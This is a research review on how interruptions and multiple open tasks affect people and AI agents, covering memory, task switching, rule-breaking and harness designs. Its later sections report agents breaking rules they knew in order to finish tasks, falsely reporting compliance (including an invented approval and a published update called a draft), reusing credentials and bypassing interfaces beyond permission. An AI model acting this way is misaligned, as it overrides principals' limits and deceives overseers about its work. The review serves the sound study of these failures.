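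Berdot and colleagues describe two other vest studies with more encouraging results. In a randomised study from 2017, Westbrook and colleagues combined a vest with other measures. Interruptions fell from 56% to 38% in the units that used them and only from 59% to 57% in the others, but the study didn't measure errors. Verweij and colleagues reported 75% fewer interruptions and 66% fewer errors after nurses began to wear vests. They had no control group, so other changes on the wards could explain some of the improvement. Many of the errors they counted were also types that the French trial left out, such as not checking a patient's identity or giving a medicine at the wrong time.

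Of the 29 nurses in the French trial who answered a survey, 93% agreed that interruptions lead to medication errors. But 55% thought the vest wasn't useful, and 28% thought it made people interrupt them more.

### Interrupted diagnoses

Alajaji and colleagues tested how interruptions affect diagnosis in three experiments with medical residents in Saudi Arabia. The residents read descriptions of real patients on a computer and typed the diagnosis they thought most likely. The researchers randomly assigned the residents to work with or without interruptions.

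In the first experiment, word puzzles and anagrams interrupted the residents in every other case. The residents could reread the case from the start afterwards, which may have made it easy to recover. So in the second experiment, the interruptions were requests from colleagues, such as a trainee asking for advice about another patient. They came between the patient's history and the test results, and the residents couldn't go back to the history. The third experiment added time pressure, with a display that always showed the residents as behind schedule.

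| Experiment | Residents | Accuracy, uninterrupted | Accuracy, interrupted | Seconds per case, uninterrupted | Seconds per case, interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Puzzles | 42 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 319 | 388 |
| 2. Requests from colleagues | 78 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 505 | 699 |
| 3. Requests and time pressure | 30 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 82 | 98 |

Accuracy is the average score per case, out of 2 in the first two experiments and out of 1 in the third. No difference in accuracy was statistically significant, and the interrupted group scored slightly higher in two of the experiments. Interrupted residents took longer in all three, but the difference was significant only in the second. It is unclear from the paper whether those times include dealing with the interruption, so some of the extra 194 seconds may not have been spent on the diagnosis.

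An earlier experiment by Monteiro and colleagues had the same outcome. Interruptions slowed doctors down but didn't make them less accurate.

These results make a large effect on accuracy unlikely, at least in a computer laboratory, but they can't rule out a small one. In the second experiment, the margin of error around the difference was about 0.16 points, so interruptions could have lowered the score by as much as 16% without the experiment detecting it. In the UNRAVEL task, ordering mistakes tripled, but the share of steps that students chose correctly fell only from 98.2% to 94.2%, a relative fall of 4%. The experiments on diagnosis were too small to detect a fall of that size.

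### Why a procedure may differ from a judgement

The results may also differ because the two kinds of work require people to remember different things. Someone following a procedure has to know which steps they have already done, and often has only their own memory to rely on. A diagnosis depends on information about the patient, much of which is in the notes or can be collected again.

A diagnosis also tends to rest on several findings that support it. One of Alajaji and colleagues' cases described a patient with an overactive thyroid who had lost weight despite a normal appetite, sweated constantly, and had trembling hands and weak muscles. A doctor who forgot the weight loss during an interruption would still have the other signs. The doctor may also have thought of the right disease before the interruption and only needed the test results to confirm it. By contrast, a nurse who can't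 remember whether a patient has had a tablet may have no other clue.

The UNRAVEL experiment fits this explanation. Interruptions made students more likely to do the wrong step, but they didn't affect the small judgements within each step, because all the information for those was on the screen. *The effect of interruption on the decision-making process* also found no overall harm to the choices people made after an interruption. Its results are consistent with people remembering part of what they had learned before the interruption and combining it with what they learned afterwards.

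Sloane and colleagues, by contrast, write that interruptions can improve performance on simple tasks but often cause errors on complex ones, which would make diagnosis the more vulnerable of the two. The disagreement may come from what counts as simple. Each choice in the UNRAVEL task was easy, but keeping track of the order was not, because nothing on the screen helped. How much a person has to remember through an interruption may predict errors better than how difficult the work is.

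The hospital evidence is inconclusive. Giving medicines is the more procedural of the two jobs, yet the French trial found hardly any difference between interrupted and uninterrupted doses. Nurses usually have a prescription and a labelled package in front of them, which may protect them the way the notes protect a doctor. The residents had only a few years of practice, so the experiments provide little evidence about experienced specialists.

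In both the UNRAVEL task and the diagnosis experiments, the computer also returned people to their original task as soon as the interruption ended, so they couldn't forget to resume it, though they could still resume it badly. On a ward, however, a doctor who would have made the right diagnosis may answer a call, move on to the next patient and never order the test to confirm it.

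## Do agents fail for the same reasons as people?

The evidence so far suggests that agents and people often make similar mistakes for different reasons. A person's memory of a goal fades, while an agent's instructions stay in its context word for word until the harness removes them. Agents and people are most alike in remembering to do something later, which both do better when something in the situation reminds them of it.

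### The same effect with different errors

*CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave 54 open models text versions of 13 psychology tasks and compared the results with human data from the original studies. In one task, 2-back, the participant reads a series of letters and says whether each one matches the letter two places earlier. Some letters are lures, which match a letter at a nearby but wrong place.

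People and models both accept lures more often than other non-matching letters, perhaps because both confuse similar memories. But the models also accepted 33% of the ordinary non-matching letters, compared with 7% for people. The earlier letters stayed visible to the models, so forgetting can't explain these errors. The models may have misunderstood the task or miscounted.

The models' errors in recalling digits were also unlike people's. They repeated nine digits correctly 75% of the time, against 33% for people, but reversed just three digits correctly 61% of the time, against 96% for people. Nearly all the models answered without reasoning first, so these figures may not apply to the models that run most agents.

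### What would show a shared cause?

Each explanation of human errors suggests something to look for in an agent.

| Human mechanism | Possible counterpart in an agent | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals fade | An instruction loses influence as text builds up after it | Neutral text weakens the instruction, and repeating it helps | Only compaction does harm |
| Similar memories interfere | Outdated values compete with the current one | Wrong answers are mostly outdated values, even at equal length | Errors are random or depend only on length |
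| A cue is missing | Nothing in the new input points to the earlier instruction | The model can state the instruction when asked, and acts on it if given a cue | The model can't state it even when asked |
| Reconfiguration is slow | Examples from the last task still shape the response | Errors peak just after a switch, then fall | Errors continue long after the switch |

### Do an agent's goals fade?

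In Altmann and Trafton's model of human memory, a goal weakens with age unless the person recalls it. Time alone doesn't weaken a goal in a language model's context. If the oak supplier takes all night to reply and nothing else enters the context, the language model gets the same text in the morning as it did the evening before.

Text that builds up before a reminder is due can make a model more likely to miss it, though. Zhang and colleagues gave a reasoning version of Qwen3-235B a fact that would later call for a reminder, then a problem from the AIME mathematics competition, and then the trigger for the reminder. They combined 100 reminders with 30 problems. The model gave about 76% of the reminders after the problems that took the least reasoning (around 3,000 tokens) and about 40% after those that took the most (around 50,000).

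Even among runs of similar length (30,000 to 50,000 tokens of reasoning), the model gave the reminder 47% of the time when it had solved the problem and 38% when it had not. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a problem beyond the model's ability leaves it with less spare capacity, much as a hard problem might preoccupy a person.

The comparison with people is doubtful because a model doesn't get tired. Its earlier reasoning can affect later reminders only through the text it leaves in the context, and a failed attempt may leave more false starts and contradictions. Researchers could test whether these matter by replacing the failed reasoning with neutral text of the same length. If the model then gave more reminders, the content of the reasoning must have caused some of the missed ones.

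### Old values that get in the way

Suppose the supplier has offered the oak at €39,800, then €39,000, then €38,500, and the agent quotes €39,000 as the current price. Psychologists call this proactive interference, in which older information blocks recall of newer information.

*Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025) gave models a long list that assigned up to 400 successive values to each of up to 46 categories, such as "visual art". The models had to report the latest value in each category. Accuracy fell by roughly the same amount each time the number of values doubled, and the wrong answers were mostly outdated values. *Learning to Forget* (2026) interprets this as a failure to suppress irrelevant text, since the model can see the right answer.

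In earlier studies of people, accuracy levelled off as more outdated items accumulated. People also benefit from being told to forget. When Wang and Sun told models to forget the earlier values, accuracy rose by less than 10 percentage points at 100 values per category, and errors clustered just before the instruction.

To test whether length was the cause, Wang and Sun kept the list the same and varied how many categories the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick got nearly all the answers right with two categories and under 5% right with 46. Length therefore can't be the only cause. But the model also had to write far more answers with 46 categories, so the drop doesn't measure interference alone.

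*LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (Chattaraj and Raj, 2026) used similar lists to compare recall of the first value with recall of the latest. With three values per category, 39 models averaged about 94% accuracy on both. With 300 values, they averaged 25% on the first and 3% on the latest. All 39 models did better on the first value overall. In comparable human experiments, new information usually disrupts memory of old information more than the reverse, although this depends on the test. Chattaraj and Raj didn't test people.

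Some of Chattaraj and Raj's results look like errors in the test. OpenAI's o1 scored 186 out of 188 on first values but only 22 on latest values. A model would score 22 if it were always right with three values per category and always wrong with ten or more. But a model that can always find the first of 300 values is unlikely to miss the last of ten every time. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 178 on first values and 170 on latest values, so a strong bias towards old values isn't inevitable. Chattaraj and Raj suggest that early text has more influence because the model can draw on it while processing everything that follows, but they didn't examine the models' internals to confirm this.

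### Cues that bring an intention back

A half-filled syringe can remind a nurse of an unfinished task. Shared words may remind a language model in a similar way. In three of the five types of scenario that Zhang and colleagues used, more than 94% of the triggers shared no content words with the earlier fact. The trigger "I've arrived", for example, doesn't mention the cello in the trunk. In a type about following rules, only 5% of the triggers shared no content words with the earlier fact, and the models still gave about 90% of the reminders even with 100,000 tokens of conversation. Performance fell sharply on the types with little overlap.

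This fits the idea that agents miss reminders because they lack a cue. But the scenarios differed in more than their wording, so a better test would change only the trigger's wording.

An explicit reminder also seems to help. In *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, o4-mini followed a formatting rule 86% of the time when it had one writing task, and 67% when the prompt also contained five arithmetic problems. It followed the rule 93% of the time when a prompt with five problems highlighted the rule and ended with a reminder. However, that prompt left out the writing task, so the lighter workload could explain part of the improvement.

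Bei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents*, built a memory system around four stages from research on people: forming an intention, keeping it, noticing the moment to act, and acting. On PM-Bench, the simulated week of postponed actions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 missed 25% of due actions with this system and 38% with one that only retrieved relevant past text. So retrieving the right memory isn't enough. But a design borrowed from psychology can work even if agents and people fail for different reasons, and some of this system's advantage may come from its ability to learn from feedback on earlier episodes.

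### Is switching slow?

In the game-based experiment *Gearshift Fellowship* (2025), people took about half a second longer right after a switch, and their accuracy was 14 percentage points lower. For agents, the pattern of errors is a better measure of any similar effect than response time. Response time is a poor measure because it depends on the computer and on how much text the model writes.

de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, gave six older open models the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. The participant sorts cards by a hidden rule, such as colour or shape, and learns only whether each choice was right. The rule changes every 10 to 15 cards. According to earlier studies, adults find the new rule in about two tries and sort 70% to 80% of cards correctly. The models sorted 27% to 44% correctly, and did no better after more cards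 under the same rule.

These models never settled on the new rule, so their failure wasn't a switch cost, which is a drop in performance that recovers after the switch. The experiment also prevented the models from reasoning before they answered. *Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility* (2025) reports human-level results on the same test for models that can process images, so not all models fail this way.

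*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) adapted the idea to agents with tools. An agent handled scheduling requests with three interchangeable groups of tools, only one of which worked at any time. At certain points, the test switched which group worked, without warning. Ye also continued each run from the same point without the switch, to separate the effect of the switch from the effect of a longer session.

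The first two columns of figures show the share of turns in which the agent completed its work. The last two show a score from 0 to 1, which is the product of the shares of calls that went to the working group after each change.

| Model | Work completed, no change | Work completed, change to an unused group | Score, no advice | Score, with advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 87% | 0.14 | 0.86 |
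| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94% | 66% | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 100% | 60% | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80% | 39% | 0.25 | 0.32 |

GPT-5.5 scored low without advice because it kept calling several groups of tools at once, which wasted calls but usually got the work done. It did well when advised to reuse whichever tool had worked most recently and to change groups after a failure, so it could evidently switch but had no good rule for when to do so. People, by contrast, are still somewhat slower and more error-prone just after switching tasks, even with time to prepare. MiMo and Gemini barely improved with the advice, and some agents used the wrong tools throughout the 25 turns after a change, which looks more like a fixed habit than slow adjustment.

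Examples in the context may keep such habits going. When Kawarada and colleagues switched GPT-4.1-mini from text to images, it scored 19% lower after one text example than after one image example. With five examples, the gap was 35%, though it may have grown partly because extra image examples help.

### When similar interruptions do less harm

Some studies of people find that an interruption does more harm when it resembles the main task, although the UNRAVEL experiment found no such difference. In *Switch-SWE*, interruptions did more harm to coding agents when the other work was distant from the main task than when it was close to it, either because close work gave the agents information they could reuse or because the "distant" group happened to contain tasks that were harder to resume.

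A follow-up by Chang and colleagues helps separate these explanations. They added a filter that mostly hides the history of other tasks. The table shows how many percentage points the agents lost to interruptions with and without the filter.

| Model | Nearby work, full history | Distant work, full history | Nearby work, filtered | Distant work, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 11 | 19 | 5 | 1 |
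| GLM-5.3 | 1 | 11 | 3 | 3 |

With the filter, the agents lost little in the distant group, even though the tasks and interruptions were the same as without it. The tasks themselves therefore weren't hard to resume, and most of the harm probably came from the history the agents could see.

Hiding information from nearby work did not lower completion rates in the nearby group. GLM-5.3 completed 46% of those interrupted tasks whether or not it was hidden, and DeepSeek rose from 34% to 42% when it was hidden. This is weak evidence against the idea that the agents reused information from nearby work. The filter keeps the history of tasks it judges to be related, so useful nearby material may have stayed visible. Hiding the rest could also have removed a distraction, which would have offset any lost benefit. With only two models and 100 tasks per group, differences of a few points could be chance.

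Similar work may also help or harm an agent depending on whether its facts still apply. A neighbouring file may contain facts that are still true and useful, while an old price from the same supplier is wrong. A researcher could test this by interrupting the same coding task with two versions of nearby work, one where a shared function stays the same and one where it differs between the copies of the project.

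### What an agent can do that a person can't

An agent can keep an exact record of its work, so the workshop's agent can look up the supplier's last offer instead of relying on a rough memory. But a record only helps if the agent consults it at the right time, and GPT-4o often failed to act on facts it could state when asked.

A harness can also restart a model with a clean context by leaving out the earlier text. People can't erase their memories this way, and models respond poorly to an instruction to forget. Even an imitation of a fresh start helps. Wang and Sun inserted an invented exchange in which the model had already reported the earlier values, followed by a new request. Gemini 2.0 Flash then did as well with 150 values per category as it normally did with 30 to 45.

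A harness can run a separate copy of the agent for each job, so no copy has to switch between jobs. But the copies may still compete for resources or lack facts that another copy has.

Researchers can also run better experiments on agents because they can copy them. A researcher can stop an agent halfway through the mailbox, duplicate its context and files, and interrupt only one copy. Nobody can copy a person, so studies of people have to compare different people or different tasks.

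### Which human findings are worth testing?

Several findings suggest specific tests for agents:

- **Mistakes cluster just after an interruption.** *Switch-SWE* scores only the final result, so it can't show whether this happens in agents. A test would have to score every step, as the UNRAVEL experiment did.
- **People forget steps that come after the main goal.** The workshop's agent might book the flight and then forget to send the client the arrival time. A test could compare this with the same message sent before the booking.
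- **Relevant cues prompt postponed actions.** The client could confirm the meeting with or without the word "ticket", while everything else stays the same.

Findings that depend on human timing shouldn't apply to agents. A four-second interruption has no fixed equivalent for an agent, and a two-second warning helps only if the agent writes something down. Agents may also lack strengths that people have. Doctors in three experiments were about as accurate after interruptions as without them, but an agent that sorts medical records could still report a patient's old blood pressure as the current one.

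## Are these alignment failures or ordinary mistakes?

Some of these failures are ordinary mistakes, such as when an agent deletes emails because compaction removed the rule against it from its context. Others are harder to excuse. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) found that agents often wrote a rule down and then broke it to finish their task. Each of those agents had only one task, so this kind of failure doesn't require working on many tasks at once, though doing so might make it more common.

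### Three ways to classify a broken rule

If the furniture workshop's agent deleted 400 newsletters without asking, people who agreed on all the facts could still disagree about whether to call this an alignment failure or an ordinary mistake.

On the *reliability view*, an alignment failure requires a wrong goal. The agent was trying to clear the mailbox, as the owner had asked, but lost track of one rule among a great deal of other text. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction between an AI that consistently pursues a goal nobody intended and one whose failures resemble industrial accidents. The distinction is useful because restoring a lost rule fixes an accident but not a wrong goal. The view is less convincing if the accidents have a pattern. An agent that keeps forgetting the rules that slow it down, but never forgets a deadline, looks biased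 towards finishing.

On the *principal's view*, alignment means acting as the principal intends, so the deletion is misalignment whatever caused it. An outsider can check this, unlike an agent's goals, which nobody can observe directly. *Workerville* (Luo, Mao et al., 2026) takes this approach. It adapts a concept from research on harmful behaviour at work. The concept requires intent in people, but agents are judged only by whether their observable behaviour undermines the user's legitimate aims. The difficulty is that the owner didn't intend the agent to add up an invoice wrongly either, and if every such error is misalignment, the word means no more than "failure". A narrower version would count only breaches of limits that the agent could have kept, for example by stopping to ask.

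On the *conflict view*, working on several tasks at once can create conflicts that no single task contains. Suppose a client in Milan lets the agent charge express delivery to the client's account, while an order for a customer in Lyon is running late. If the agent had only the Lyon order, it would have to use slower delivery or ask for more money. With both jobs open, it can charge the Lyon delivery to the Milan client's account. This may happen even if the agent remembers every instruction, and testing the two jobs separately would never reveal the problem.

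Two studies support the conflict view by analogy. Luo and colleagues gave six models the same 210 tasks in different surroundings. Agents disclosed information without authorisation in 16.5% of cases with no bad influences, 60.1% with two, and 50.3% with three. But these influences included a supervisor demanding shortcuts and colleagues approving of them, which put much more direct pressure on an agent than a second task does.

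In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) trained agents to imitate either a teacher that worked safely or one that ignored safety. The two teachers were about equally easy to imitate on the training tasks, but the safe one was considerably harder to imitate on new tasks. They argue that how to do a task safely depends on the task's details in a more complicated way than how to do it without regard to safety. If so, safe habits learned on separate jobs may not carry over to a new combination of jobs, though the researchers tested new tasks only one at a time.

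### Four tests

| Test | If the agent lost track of the rule | If it put finishing first |
|---|---|---|
| Ask it to state the rule | It can't, or gets it wrong | It can |
| Remind it of the rule | It complies again | It may break the rule anyway |
| Compare many of its errors | Some help to finish the task and others get in the way | Most help to finish the task |
| Read its final report | It doesn't mention the violation, because it noticed none | It justifies the violation or hides it |

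These tests help distinguish the reliability view from the other explanations of a particular failure. They can't settle whether the principal's view is right, because under that view a broken rule is an alignment failure whatever the test results.

### Knowing a rule and breaking it

Lee and colleagues put agents in simulated organisations and gave them 97 kinds of task that they couldn't fully complete without breaking a rule. In one, a payment needed two signatures and had only one. Everyone who could approve an exception was away, so the right action was to stop and report. The rule appeared either in the user's request or in an internal document that the request pointed to. In "persistent" runs, the harness also instructed the agent to finish the task and made it resume, up to six times, if it stopped early.

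| Where the rule appeared | Violations, ordinary runs | Violations, persistent runs |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| Internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

These figures are averages over 12 open models, whose results varied widely. In persistent runs, GLM 5.3 broke 1.0% of the rules in documents and gpt-oss-120b broke 89.7%.

The agents had rarely overlooked the rule. In 98.3% of the document violations in persistent runs, the rule had appeared on the agent's screen before it first used a work tool. A judge model examined 98 of these violations and found that in 87 of them the agent had written the rule in its reasoning before acting. This is stronger evidence than the correct answers Zhu and Yuan's models usually gave, because nobody had asked these agents about the rule.

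So losing track explains few of these violations, but the violations aren't evidence of a secret goal either. In the judged violations, the agent's most common reason for overriding the rule was the user's goal. The agents seem to have given the user's request too much weight relative to the organisation's rules. This complicates the principal's view, because the user wanted the payment made and the organisation wanted it held, so someone has to decide whose intention counts.

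Models without tools also depart from rules they can state. *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026) tested seven models on revising research proposals within fixed limits while the user kept asking for more novelty or additional components. The models could restate the limits almost perfectly, but the share of final proposals that departed from at least one limit ranged from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 93.4% for Llama-3.3-70B. Most of these proposals stretched a limit without clearly breaking it. A stricter judge model put the range at 42.1% to 98.7%.

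A model that can't state a rule may still follow it. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026), extra training raised a model's compliance with a set of rules from 4% to 90%, while its score for listing those rules fell from 0.48 to 0.16 out of 5. If a model gives the wrong answer when asked what a rule is, that is therefore weak evidence that the rule had no influence.

### Does a reminder restore compliance?

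Reminders often work, as they did after long histories in SCARBench. In *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, highlighting a formatting rule helped most when the model worked with long news articles, raising compliance by 13 to 21 percentage points.

Kruthof's results were mixed. When the models had to restate the limits twice along the way, the share of proposals that departed from a limit fell from 55.4% to 36.0% for Qwen3-235B, but barely changed for Llama-3.3-70B (93.4% to 92.1%) and stayed at 25.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The user kept asking for improvements after each reminder, which may have undone some of the benefit.

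An agent that starts following a rule after a reminder may not have forgotten it, because repeating a rule also signals that it matters. If the workshop's owner says "remember, delete nothing without asking", an agent that had been putting speed first might comply too. A reminder that fails is better evidence of the cause, since an agent that breaks a rule it has just restated can't have forgotten it.

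### Do errors scatter or favour finishing?

Hägele and colleagues, some of them at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, studied in January 2026 whether failures become more random as tasks get harder. They ran models on the same question or coding task many times, usually at least 30, and divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much its results differ between runs. Failures are more random when variance makes up a larger share of the error.

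That share grew as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. The extra time that hard questions take doesn't fully explain this, because even on the same question, runs with more reasoning were more random than shorter ones, though about as accurate. Larger models in the Qwen3 family were less random than smaller ones on easy questions, but equally random or more so on the hardest ones. If this holds for agents with several jobs, switching between them for a long time should produce more accidents of the kind the reliability view describes.

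But failures can happen at random and still help the agent finish its task every time. Suppose the workshop's agent breaks the deletion rule in a share p of its runs on a given mailbox, and each run is scored 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. Then bias² is p², variance is p(1 − p), and the share of error that comes from variance is 1 − p. With p = 10%, the failures count as 90% random, even if every one cleared the mailbox faster. If the agent instead broke the rule in every run on one mailbox out of ten and never on the others, the overall rate would still be 10%, but the failures would count as 0% random. The measure shows how predictable the violations are, but not whether they help the agent finish.

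Hägele and colleagues also used tasks with clear right answers, where they saw no serious mismatch between what training rewarded and what people wanted. They warn that bias could dominate where there is such a mismatch. One example would be training that rewards finished tasks and overlooks broken rules.

The pattern of failures may depend on the kind of rule. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) gave 15 models one to 12 rules for a text, such as a required number of sentences. The models' failures on different rules were nearly independent, which suggests that they were separate slips. Breaking a limit on tool calls helps a model finish its task, whereas breaking a rule like these usually doesn't. *CCTU* (2026), a test of tool use under constraints, found that limits on the number of calls were a common source of violations. Every model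 broke some constraint in more than half of the cases. The paper suggests that training rewards models for eventually succeeding by trial and error, but it doesn't test this.

The persistent runs in *Unfinished-Bench* are better evidence, because Lee and colleagues changed the pressure to finish and kept the tasks the same. Violations rose in 21 of the 24 combinations of model and rule position. Sending the agent an automated marker when it stopped, without telling it to continue, made no significant difference in 23 of the 24. The instruction to finish therefore seems to have caused most of the rise.

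### Harmful side effects on single tasks

Agents put finishing the task first even when they have only one and nobody is rushing them. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) tests agents on 108 computer tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. One agent published a software project along with a secret key that someone had left in one of its files. Another noticed that only 398 MB of disk space remained and downloaded 372 MB of audio anyway, which filled the disk. A third repeatedly shut down an office program and ignored its warnings about recovering documents.

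The paper gives examples of these side effects but no overall rate. It does count how often agents forced their way past obstacles. In 216 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, they extracted hidden data from applications in about 14% and bypassed the visible interface in about 33%. Not all of this is harmful. Most of Claude Opus 4.7's bypasses involved changing the system, and a user might be happy with some of those changes.

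GPT-5.5 also reused credentials from an existing session to take actions in seven tasks, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in five. This resembles charging the Lyon delivery to the Milan account. In both cases, the agent uses access because it is available. This also weakens the conflict view, because extra jobs may give an agent more permissions to misuse without giving it any new tendency to misuse them.

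### Does the agent report what it did?

An agent that never noticed a violation can't report it, but one that wrote down the rule beforehand has less of an excuse. Lee and colleagues' judge model read the final reports from 178 violations in persistent runs. Adding up its results for all 12 models gives:

- 67 reports that disclosed the violation, often with a justification
- 60 that falsely claimed compliance
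- 49 that described the action without calling it a violation
- 2 that left it out

Some of the false reports are hard to attribute to lost context. Muse Glimmer 30B had to submit a financial return that lacked the finance chief's signature. It recorded an approval that nobody had given, submitted the return and presented the approval as fact. gpt-oss-120b published a status update without the required sign-off, notifying 6,412 email subscribers, and then reported that the update was still a draft.

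A false report can also come from carelessness. Kruthof asked the models to end with a checklist of the limits. The five commercial models' checklists covered 229 limits that their proposals had departed from. The models marked 223 of these as met and flagged none as a problem. A checklist that almost always gives the same answer looks more like form-filling than concealment, but it is no more useful to the owner than a deceptive one.

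### More actions and more agents

Working on several jobs at once takes more actions and often more than one agent. Both are associated with more violations, so it is hard to tell whether concurrency itself is a cause. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 210 tasks with hidden checks on which tools and files they used and what information they shared. The number of violations rose with the number of actions, though this doesn't mean that each action became riskier. GPT-5.4 took many more actions in Codex than in OpenClaw, and had a higher completion score (0.76 against 0.66) but a lower score for keeping within its permissions (0.34 against 0.53).

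Teams of agents did worse than single agents on both measures Liu and colleagues could compare. Teams scored 0.64 for using only permitted tools, compared with 0.91 for single agents, and 0.63 for accessing only permitted resources, compared with 0.85. Each agent in a team has a role with its own permissions, so a team also has more permission limits it can violate. If the workshop's agent handed its three jobs to subagents and violations went up, the cause could be the three jobs, the extra actions or the division into roles.

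### Counting violations as tasks are added

Experiments that vary the number of open tasks and also count violations are hard to find. Jaye and colleagues varied the number of tasks and Zhu and colleagues varied the workload, but both measured task completion, not violations. *AgBench* (2026), which tests agents for personal devices, also measures completion. On one machine, agents that relied on the device's own model completed 31 of 60 tasks when few ran at once and 22 when more did. Context errors and timeouts caused much of the decline. The studies by Lee, Liu and Luo and their colleagues count violations but don't vary the number of open tasks.

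Completion scores don't reliably show whether an agent broke a rule. In *Concordat* (2026), a customer-service agent had to get a clear yes before changing a booking. In one set of runs with impatient customers, it made an unconfirmed change in 13 tasks, and eight of these still got full marks because the booking ended up as expected.

In a direct experiment, a researcher could give the workshop's agent one, three or ten open jobs and count violations per opportunity in the mailbox job. The single-job version would need a longer mailbox, so that the agent took as many actions as it did with ten jobs. To test the conflict view, the researcher could leave the Milan account available in every version but finish the Milan job beforehand in some. If the agent charged the Lyon delivery to that account just as often after the Milan job had ended, the cause would be leftover access. If it did so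 more often while both jobs were open, working on them at the same time would be adding a separate risk.

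## Which designs reduce these failures?

Good evidence supports two remedies. Hiding other tasks' history removed most of the loss that interruptions caused in two coding agents, and restoring the rules after each compaction kept agents from breaking them. To-do lists and reminders helped less. Giving each task to its own subagent keeps the tasks from mixing, but the main agent then has to brief the subagents and combine their work.

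A remedy can also test an explanation. If agents fail because other tasks take up space in their context, hiding those tasks should help when several are open and make little difference when only one is. A remedy that helps equally in both cases may still be useful, but its success isn't evidence that working on several tasks at once causes the failures.

### Showing the agent one task at a time

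Chang and colleagues built an add-on for OpenCode, the harness in which DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3 took the interruption test. It leaves the stored conversation alone and changes only what the model sees. Suppose the furniture workshop's owner writes "offer the supplier €38,000". The add-on would do the following:

1. It assigns the request to a task. An extra call to a language model compares the request with a list of known tasks and the user's earlier messages, and here it would choose the oak negotiation.
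2. It selects the history of that task and any related ones. Each request stays together with the actions and tool results that followed it. General instructions also stay visible. If the model's confidence in the assignment is below 0.8, the agent sees the full history.
3. It adds a short record of the task's goal, constraints, progress, remaining work, relevant files and open questions. The record distinguishes what the user required, what the tools reported and what the agent merely claimed.
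4. It drops older steps that the record covers, but keeps the user's own requests word for word.

The distinction between reports and claims could have helped in the Click session, where the agent wrongly treated the first request as done.

The table shows the percentage of tasks that each agent completed.

| Version | DeepSeek, uninterrupted | DeepSeek, interrupted | GLM, uninterrupted | GLM, interrupted |
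|---|---|---|---|---|
| No add-on | 46.5 | 31.5 | 49.0 | 43.0 |
| Selected history | 45.5 | 42.5 | 49.5 | 46.5 |
| Selected history and record | 46.0 | 47.0 | 49.5 | 48.5 |

The uninterrupted scores barely changed, so the add-on fixed a problem specific to interrupted sessions. Selecting the history produced 11.0 points of DeepSeek's 15.5-point improvement and 3.5 points of GLM's 5.5-point improvement. This suggests the agents failed mainly because they could see the other tasks, and less because they lacked a summary of their own.

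It is uncertain how much each of the two causes contributed, though. Both versions of the add-on also told OpenCode's summariser to preserve the requirements and remaining work of every open task, so better summaries may explain part of the first gain. The record's gains were nine tasks for DeepSeek and four for GLM, out of 200, and the smaller gain could easily be chance. Because the record replaces older steps, it may also have helped by shortening the context.

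Requests in the test were easy to assign to tasks because each one named its folder. But a message such as "tell them Thursday is fine" could be about the supplier or the client in Milan, and a confident wrong guess would hide the history the agent needs. The coding tasks were also independent of each other, so the test can't show how much hiding the client's May deadline would hurt the agent's negotiation for oak.

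### Planning, memory and stored examples

CORPGEN, the system that Jaye and colleagues built for agents with dozens of open tasks, combines several remedies:

- **Planning:** The agent sets goals for the month, breaks them into 6 to 12 tasks a day, and picks its next actions from the day's plan. It doesn't have to weigh up every open task before each step.
- **Separate contexts:** Subagents do web research and operate the office applications. The main agent receives only their results.
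- **Layered memory:** A working memory starts afresh in each cycle of work. A second store holds plans and summaries, and a third lets the agent search older material by similarity.
- **Selective summaries:** When the context passes 4,000 tokens, the system keeps tool calls, changes in task status, plan updates and errors word for word, and compresses the rest.
- **Stored examples:** When a task succeeds, the system saves the steps that worked. It shows them to the agent when a similar task comes up in the same application.

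The paper's list of what to keep word for word doesn't include users' rules, so a summary could still omit the workshop's rule about deletion.

Jaye and colleagues added the parts in stages. The Windows agent UFO2 completed two of 46 office tasks on its own and four with the planning loop, context management and summaries. Adding explicit tools for planning and tracking tasks did not change the total. Adding stored examples raised it to seven, the largest gain, but the examples would probably help an agent with a single task too. Jaye and colleagues did not test the separate contexts by themselves, although these are the most direct remedy for mixing tasks up.

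Even the gain from stored examples is uncertain, because in the paper's other table UFO2 completed five tasks on its own and the full system completed seven.

The experiment that varied the number of tasks is more relevant to working on many tasks at once. With about 12 tasks, CORPGEN made no difference to any of the three agents. With 46, it raised their completion rates by 3.3 to 7.6 percentage points. A design that reduces overload should produce this pattern, but the gains amount to only about two to four tasks per agent. The sessions with about 12 tasks were also too small to show a modest benefit.

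### Keeping rules out of the summariser's reach

If agents break rules because compaction deletes the rules, putting them back should solve the problem. Chen tested this with a method called Constraint Pinning. The harness copies each rule into a separate store that the summariser can't change, puts the exact wording back into the context after every compaction, and checks that it is there.

When the rule was pinned, violations across seven models fell from 30% to zero in 189 runs. This suggests a true rate below about 2% in these scenarios. A pinned rule takes up about 47 tokens, so 30 rules would need only about 1,400. In another test on three models, the agents still followed the relevant rule when it was pinned among 15 others, which is encouraging for agents that handle many tasks.

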